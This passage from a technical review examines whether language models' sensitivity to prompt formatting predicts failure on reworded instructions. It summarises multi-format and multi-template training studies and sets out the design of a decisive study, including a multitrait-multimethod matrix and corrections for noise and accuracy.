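GPT-4.1 was only about two points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but its range was a sixth as wide. DeepSeek V3 was much more accurate than GPT-4.1 but slightly more sensitive. Accuracy on these tasks therefore explains little of the difference in sensitivity, although the models differ in many other ways. These ranges are averages, and some tasks had ranges of 8 to 10 points. Voting narrowed the range in 19 of 20 cases, but it doesn't make the model itself less sensitive.

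### Training on several types of question

*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "format" to mean the type of question. Changing the type of question alters a prompt much more than a formatting edit does. The plant question from the discussion of scoring could take these four forms.

| Type | Prompt | Right reply |
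|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis? A. oxygen B. carbon dioxide C. nitrogen D. helium | B |
| True or false | Plants take in nitrogen for photosynthesis. Is this correct? | False |
| Fill in the blank | The gas that plants take in for photosynthesis is (blank). | carbon dioxide |
| Open | What gas do plants take in for photosynthesis? | carbon dioxide |

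When a question has no answer options, a model has to recall the answer instead of recognising it. A guess is right half the time on the true-or-false version and almost never on the open one. A model can therefore pass one type of question and fail another even if layout and wording don't affect it.

Liu and colleagues started with 80,694 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They kept 11,842 that language models could convert into all four types, with three paraphrases of each type. Annotators who checked a sample judged that about 98 percent of the rewrites kept the meaning and 92 percent kept the answer. The team trained on 9,476 of the questions and tested on the other 2,366.

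They trained copies of GLM4-9B on different mixes. One mix had all four types for every question. Two others had all four types for 30 percent of the questions and only multiple choice for the rest. In one of these, the 30 percent were chosen at random, and in the other, they were the questions on which the untrained model's accuracy varied most between types. A control mix used only multiple choice, repeated until it had as many examples as the 30 percent mixes. A question counted as solved in a type if the model got at least two of the three paraphrases right.

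| Training | Multiple choice (%) | True or false (%) | Fill in (%) | Open (%) | Solved in all four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| Four types, all questions | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 19.6 |
| Four types, random 30% | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 17.0 |
| Four types, most variable 30% | 51.1 | 73.9 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 17.8 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 12.1 |

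Liu and colleagues conclude that the variety of question types caused the improvement, and the control supports them, since the same amount of multiple-choice training left the last column unchanged. But variety also raised accuracy on every type. If success on each type were independent, the accuracies in the first two rows would give all-four rates of 2.0 and 4.5 percent. The real rates are higher because some questions are easy in every form, but the calculation shows that higher accuracy alone could have more than doubled the all-four rate, which rose by 62 percent. The model may therefore not have become more consistent at a given level of accuracy.

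The control also provides the only test on question types that were absent from training. Its accuracy rose by 5.5 points on multiple choice and by less than one on true or false, didn't change on open questions, and fell by about two points on fill-in questions. The control saw three wordings of every question, so practice with varied wording in one type did not carry over to the others. However, no copy was trained on a single wording, so the effect of the paraphrases themselves is unknown.

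Little of the gain carried over to new tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, full training on all four types raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points on any type. The larger GLM4-32B, without any of this training, solved 26.0 percent of the original test questions in all four types, more than the 9B model did after full training.

Liu and colleagues don't report how often the three paraphrases within a question type received different marks. Because the multiple-choice control also trained on paraphrases, that figure could show whether training on varied question types helped with rewording. It would have helped if the models trained on four types received the same mark across the three multiple-choice wordings more often than the control did. The study also didn't test instruction following. When a program couldn't extract an answer, language models judged the content,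 so many responses in the wrong form would not have been marked as failures.

### Training on many prompt templates

Training on varied templates is closer to ordinary rewording. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from types of task not used in training. Each dataset had several human-written templates. In one test task, some templates ask for the "most plausible cause" and list two options below, while another puts both options in quotation marks at the start.

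The table compares training on one template per dataset with training on all the templates in random order. Scores measure overlap with the right answer on a scale of 0 to 100, and the ranges show how scores vary across the test templates.

| Model | Average, one template | Average, all templates | Range, one template | Range, all templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.4 | 55.4 | 31.0 | 22.6 |
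| Qwen3-8B | 63.4 | 66.8 | 33.7 | 28.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.9 | 53.1 | 41.9 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 64.2 | 21.1 | 26.3 |

The range narrowed for the three models whose average rose by more than three points, and widened for the one whose average barely changed. The skill view predicts this pattern, though four models is a small sample. Training on all templates also takes more steps, so Sadrieh and Štefánik gave the two small models five passes through the single-template data. For Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the average by 1.5 points and narrowed the range to 36.5. Extra training therefore explains part of the improvement, and varied templates add to it.

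Sadrieh's thesis, which uses the same four models, also tried to change how a model learns from several templates at once. Each template gives its own gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each of the model's parameters. On Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates pulled in opposite directions on 57 percent of the parameters. Ordinary training averages the gradients, so these partly cancel. The thesis's method, Prompt-TIES, combines them in three steps:

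1. In each template's gradient, set the smallest 20 percent of values to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining values and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the values that have the same sign as the total.

Suppose three templates give one parameter the values 0.6, 0.3 and −0.3. Their ordinary average is 0.2. Because their total is positive, Prompt-TIES averages only 0.6 and 0.3 and gets 0.45. A variant, Prompt-DARE, replaces the first step with one that drops a random 20 percent of values and scales up the rest.

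On the two small models, both methods roughly halved how much an item's score varied between templates. For Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy was also the best of any method. For Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy was lower than with the best ordinary training, which suggests that sensitivity can fall without a matching gain in skill. But the measure of variation excludes items that a model gets wrong under every template, so the average usually falls when training turns an item from sometimes right to always wrong. Sadrieh examined six highly variable items and found that Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template on four of them, including one it always got wrong. The advantage disappeared on the two 8B models, which were trained with LoRA.

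Another experiment in the thesis bears on the surface-form view. A method called CoIN trains a model to give equivalent prompts similar internal representations. It normally compares representations at the end of the answer, but Sadrieh also tried comparing them at the end of the prompt, before the model has seen any answer. Equivalent prompts became far more similar to each other than to prompts for other items. The difference in similarity was 0.61 on both small models, compared with 0.21 and 0.08 under ordinary CoIN. Yet answers became no steadier, and the average score fell by 0.4 points on one model and 4.4 on the other. If sensitivity came simply from equivalent prompts having distant representations, bringing them closer together should have helped.

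Penalising inconsistent outputs directly had limited success too. On the two Llama models, a consistency penalty called PPCL produced the closest agreement between output probabilities on templates seen in training, but it lost this advantage on new tasks with new templates. Seleznyov and colleagues adapted the same method for layouts and also got poor results. Consistency learned on one set of prompts may not extend even to similar prompts, so if training on layouts failed to improve consistency across wordings, that alone would not prove that the two failures have separate causes.

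The templates in these tests were new to the models, but they changed wording and structure together. Neither study varied layout or wording alone, so the gains could come from either. Most tasks needed short answers, and neither study tested requirements such as word limits or JSON. Fine-tuning did teach the models the expected form of reply. Llama 3.2 1B scored 5.1 before training, largely because it didn't follow the prompt format, and 47.9 after training on one template per dataset.

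### Transfer between layout and wording

None of these experiments measured transfer in either direction. Seleznyov and colleagues varied only the layout during training but did not test paraphrases, and no experiment varied only the wording during training and then tested new layouts. None tested whether training on varied layouts helps a model meet output requirements in reworded instructions.

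The closest evidence is still the experiment by Chatterjee and colleagues, in which training on FLAN made two small models less sensitive to templates on MMLU but not to paraphrases. This suggests that the two sensitivities have separate causes, but FLAN varies tasks and wordings as well as layouts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of training on layout. A developer who makes a model less sensitive to formatting has no good evidence yet that it will also handle rewordings better.

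## What a decisive study would look like

Researchers could use existing models to determine whether formatting sensitivity predicts failure on reworded instructions. They would have to test many models on the same items, keep formatting edits separate from paraphrases, and rule out noise, accuracy and scoring as explanations for any correlation.

### Items, versions and repeated runs

Researchers could write 400 new questions, so that no model can have memorised them. Each question would have two versions, one with answer options and one without. Each version would have an original prompt, six formatting edits that keep the wording, and six paraphrases that keep the layout. Every prompt would also include an output requirement, such as giving the answer alone in capital letters. Running each prompt four times would produce 41,600 replies per model. Testing 46 models, as Dong and colleagues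 did, would take about 1.9 million runs, less than a third of the number in Mizrahi and colleagues' study.

Checking the paraphrases would take more human work. There are 2,400 of them if both types of question share the same rewordings. Srikanth and colleagues validated more than that by hand, requiring each paraphrase to keep the correct answer, contradict nothing in the context, and fit the situation described. One of their items concerns two men carrying skateboards who adjust their wheels as they walk. "Changing the settings on their wheels" was acceptable, but a version in which the men re-wax their boards was not, because waxing is a different event even if it might support the same answer.

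The checkers should also be independent of the writer. Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8 percent of the altered prompts in their check kept all the crucial information. But GPT-4o wrote their paraphrases and was also one of the judges, so it could have missed its own mistakes. People who did not write the paraphrases and have not seen any model's answers would be better checkers.

The repeated runs measure rerun noise, which is how often a model's marks change when the prompt stays the same. Suppose model A gets different marks on 2 percent of items when the same prompt runs twice, and on 12 percent when the layout changes. For model B, the figures are 10 and 14 percent. Subtracting the noise leaves 10 points for A and 4 for B, so A is more sensitive to layout even though B's raw figure is higher. The formatting score should compare the six layouts with one another, and the paraphrase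 score should do the same with the six paraphrases. If both scores used the original prompt as a baseline, one unlucky reply to it could affect both.

The researchers score each reply separately for content and form, so that a model that writes prose instead of a label doesn't fail both the formatting and paraphrase tests for that reason alone. They then use each score to calculate robustness to formatting and to paraphrase.

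The last part is an instruction-following test that plays no part in calculating the robustness scores. It would use requests and types of requirement that appear nowhere else in the study, such as word limits or forbidden words, and each request would have several checked rewordings. The test would measure how often a model fails a rewording of a request that it reliably satisfies in the original wording. The researchers would predict this failure rate twice, once from accuracy alone and once from accuracy and the formatting score. If the second prediction is no better for models that were not used to fit it, the formatting test doesn't improve on accuracy as a predictor of these failures.

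### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two kinds of edit and two types of question give each model four robustness scores for content. Psychologists have long had a similar problem with personality tests, where two questionnaires can agree simply because both are questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Here the traits are robustness to formatting edits and robustness to paraphrase, and the methods are multiple choice and open answers. The correlations below are invented.

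| | Formatting, multiple choice | Paraphrase, multiple choice | Formatting, open | Paraphrase, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
| Paraphrase, multiple choice | 0.30 | (0.80) | | |
| Formatting, open | 0.65 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Paraphrase, open | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.75) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. A score's reliability is its correlation with a second, independent measurement of the same thing, for example on another set of items.

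Campbell and Fiske expect correlations between measurements of the same trait by different methods (0.65 and 0.60 here) to be clearly above zero. These should also be higher than the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method (0.15 and 0.10), and preferably higher than those between different traits measured by the same method (0.30 and 0.25). This matrix meets all three conditions, so it supports two separate traits. A fourth condition is that the traits show the same pattern of correlations under every method, which can't be checked here because two traits have only one correlation per method. Adding a third trait, such as robustness to spelling mistakes, would make that check possible.

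The next table compares this matrix with two other possible outcomes.

| Pair of scores | Two traits | One trait | Question type dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same edit, different question type | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.15, 0.10 |
| Different edit, same question type | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.70, 0.65 |
| Different edit and question type | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.05 |

If there is one trait, multiple-choice tests of formatting and of paraphrase predict robustness to paraphrase on open questions equally well (both 0.60), so developers could use the cheaper test. In the last column, formatting and paraphrase results correlate only when both tests use the same type of question. Researchers who used only multiple choice would find a correlation of 0.70 and could easily mistake it for evidence of a general trait.

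This is a realistic risk with language models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format correlated more strongly with one another than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept.

High correlations throughout the matrix would support a shared factor but would not identify it. Campbell and Fiske discuss tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. The two subjects correlated at 0.63 on verbal questions and 0.64 on pictorial ones, and even scores that shared neither subject nor question type correlated at 0.45 and 0.49. These correlations could reflect general workshop experience or features that all the tests shared, such as multiple-choice answers. Campbell and Fiske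 call the general factor "uninterpretable" until someone adds more varied traits and methods. In a study of language models, general skill or the use of a single judge for every score could similarly raise all the correlations.

What counts as a trait also depends on the question. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a matrix for language models in which paraphrasing is one of the methods, so a change in score between wordings is a measurement problem. The study described here would aim to measure that change. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) recommend analysing traits and methods in the same way because either can turn out to be the more important influence.

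### Correcting for noisy scores

A weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that two traits are separate, because random error in either score lowers the correlation between them. If the errors are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2).

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.30, or about 0.33. A researcher who ignored the measurement noise might conclude that sensitivity to formatting and failure on reworded instructions are only weakly related.

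Dividing 0.33 by √0.30 recovers the 0.6, but it magnifies the uncertainty as well. With 46 models, the 95 percent interval for an observed correlation of 0.33 runs from about 0.04 to 0.57. After the same division it runs from 0.08 to just over 1, which is almost no information. Testing more items is a better solution. If a test becomes k times as long with items of the same quality, a reliability of ρ rises to

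kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With four times as many items, the two reliabilities rise to 0.80 and 0.86, and the observed correlation to about 0.50.

To estimate reliability, the researchers can split the items into two random halves, score each model on both, and correlate the scores. They can then use the same formula with k = 2 to adjust this correlation to the full set of items. Marsh and colleagues prefer to estimate the corrected correlations directly, with a statistical model that uses several measurements of each trait, and demonstrated this on data from 18,047 people. A few dozen language models are probably too few for this method, so split halves are the practical choice.

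Noise is a bigger problem when comparing individual items than when comparing models. A model's score averages over 400 questions, but an item's score depends on a few dozen replies, most of which may be identical. Item comparisons therefore need more runs per item, although they can use hundreds of items instead of a few dozen models.

### Controlling for accuracy

General skill is the most likely alternative explanation for a shared factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that standard methods for extracting underlying capabilities from many benchmark scores often produce little more than a measure of model size. A "general robustness" factor could easily be another measure of model size.

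If F is formatting robustness, P is paraphrase robustness and A is accuracy, the partial correlation between F and P, controlling for A, is

(r_FP − r_FA × r_PA) / √((1 − r_FA²)(1 − r_PA²)).

Suppose F and P correlate at 0.7, and each correlates at 0.8 with accuracy. The partial correlation between F and P, controlling for accuracy, is (0.7 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.17. The formatting test would then add little to what accuracy already predicts about robustness to paraphrase, even though it looked like a good predictor on its own.

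Controlling for accuracy may not remove the whole effect of skill, because accuracy scores are noisy. If skill explained the whole correlation between F and P, that correlation would be 0.64 and the true partial correlation would be zero. But if the accuracy score had a reliability of 0.8, the calculated partial correlation would be about 0.26, which researchers could mistake for a shared weakness. They should measure accuracy on many items to reduce the noise. These items should be different from the ones used to measure robustness, because accuracy limits how often answers can flip on the same items.

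The formula also assumes linear relationships, which may not hold for very weak models because they can be consistent by always being wrong. Choosing questions on which every model scores well above chance would avoid most of that problem.

Controlling for accuracy could also hide some of the weakness the study is meant to detect. If reliance on surface form makes a model misread some of the original questions, it lowers accuracy as well as robustness, so accuracy is not purely a measure of skill. The researchers should report the correlation with and without the control, since the true contribution of surface form may lie between the two.

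### The number of models and families

Even with 46 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a wide 95 percent interval, from about 0.25 to 0.69. That would be a clear improvement on the eight-model comparison in *Brittlebench*, where the interval included zero, but it would still cover both a weak link and a fairly strong one. A partial correlation of 0.17 would have an interval of about −0.13 to 0.44. Detecting an effect that small with 80 percent probability would take about 280 models.

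These calculations treat every model as an independent observation, but models from one family are not independent. They often share training data, a tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and a fine-tuning method. If a company trains a whole series on varied layouts and wordings, every model in it may do well on both tests. Ten such models would count as closer to one observation than ten, because their results reflect that company's methods rather than language models in general.

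If the 46 models came from 12 families and all the models in a family had identical scores, the study would have only 12 independent observations, and the interval around 0.5 would widen to between −0.10 and 0.83. Scores vary within real families, so the true uncertainty lies between what 12 and 46 independent observations would give.

Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models came from 31 families, dealt with this by resampling whole families, a method called a cluster bootstrap. Families are drawn at random, some more than once and others not at all, and the correlation is recalculated from all the models in the families drawn. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results gives the interval. Adding a new family therefore helps more than adding another size of a model already in the study. Several sizes per family are still useful, because they show whether the correlation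 also holds among models with similar training.

### What the DOVE dataset could contribute

Some of the data needed may already exist. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) published about 250 million model replies to multiple-choice questions. It covers 7,800 questions, 100 from each of 78 sources, with over 6,500 versions of each question. The versions combine six styles of option label, seven separators between options, several option orders, 13 instruction templates, and prompts with or without worked examples.

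DOVE is best suited to comparing individual items. For each model, a researcher could keep the template and option order fixed and measure how much the answer to each question varies across the 42 combinations of label and separator, then keep the label and separator fixed and measure how much it varies across templates. With 7,800 questions, the sampling error in the correlation between the two measures would be about ±0.02, far smaller than in any comparison between models.

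The study would have to keep the order of the answer options fixed, because some prompt versions always put the correct answer first and others always put it last. One model, OLMoE, had accuracy ranging from 1 to 99 percent across versions on HellaSwag (choosing the right ending for a passage). A model that nearly always chose the first option would produce such a range even if layout had no effect.

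The templates are a weaker test of wording. Many of them change the layout too, for instance by adding "Question:" and "Choices:" or moving line breaks. Three are nearly pure rewordings of one another:

- "Please answer the following question:"
- "Please address the following question:"
- "Could you provide a response to the following question:"

None of the 13 templates rewords the question itself, a limitation shared with Kamal and colleagues' study.

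DOVE also can't show whether the same models are fragile in both ways. The original release covers five models from three families, none larger than 8 billion parameters, although Habba and colleagues later added results for Llama 3.3 70B. DOVE has no open questions, so it could fill in only the multiple-choice part of the matrix. It also has no instruction-following test, and Habba and colleagues don't describe any repeated runs.

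The stored data make up for some of this. The full two-terabyte version contains complete token-level probabilities, which a researcher could use to estimate how close a model was to choosing another answer. It also contains the full replies. Habba and colleagues scored each reply by finding the option closest in meaning, and others could rescore the replies with exact matching to see how many flips come from the scorer. But the templates rarely specify the form of the reply, so there is little basis for scoring form separately.

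### The result each view predicts

The full study could distinguish the four views because they predict different combinations of results. The second and third columns below refer to content scores, corrected for noise.

| View | Correlation between formatting and paraphrase robustness | After controlling for accuracy | Value of the formatting test for the held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on surface form | High, including across question types | Much of it remains | Improves on accuracy alone |
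| Limited skill | High, including across question types | Close to zero | Adds almost nothing to accuracy |
| Separate weaknesses | Low, though each kind of robustness carries over between question types | Still low | Adds almost nothing |
| Scoring | Hard to measure, because content rarely changes under either edit | Little left to explain | Helps only through the form score |

The skill view and the view that the weaknesses are separate both predict a low correlation after controlling for accuracy. A study therefore has to distinguish them by the correlation before that control, which only the skill view predicts will be high.

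The views also imply different results for individual questions. If models rely on surface form, questions whose answers change under reformatting should also tend to have answers that change under paraphrase, even among questions on which the model was equally confident. On the skill view, that overlap should disappear once confidence is held equal. If the weaknesses are separate, there should be little overlap even before controlling for confidence. If scoring is responsible, the overlap should appear under exact-match scoring and disappear when graders judge only the content of the answers.

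Sensitivity to formatting and failure on reworded instructions could also turn out to be separate weaknesses when the study scores content, but the same weakness when it scores form. A formatting test would then predict which models break output requirements in reworded prompts, but not which ones misunderstand a reworded question.
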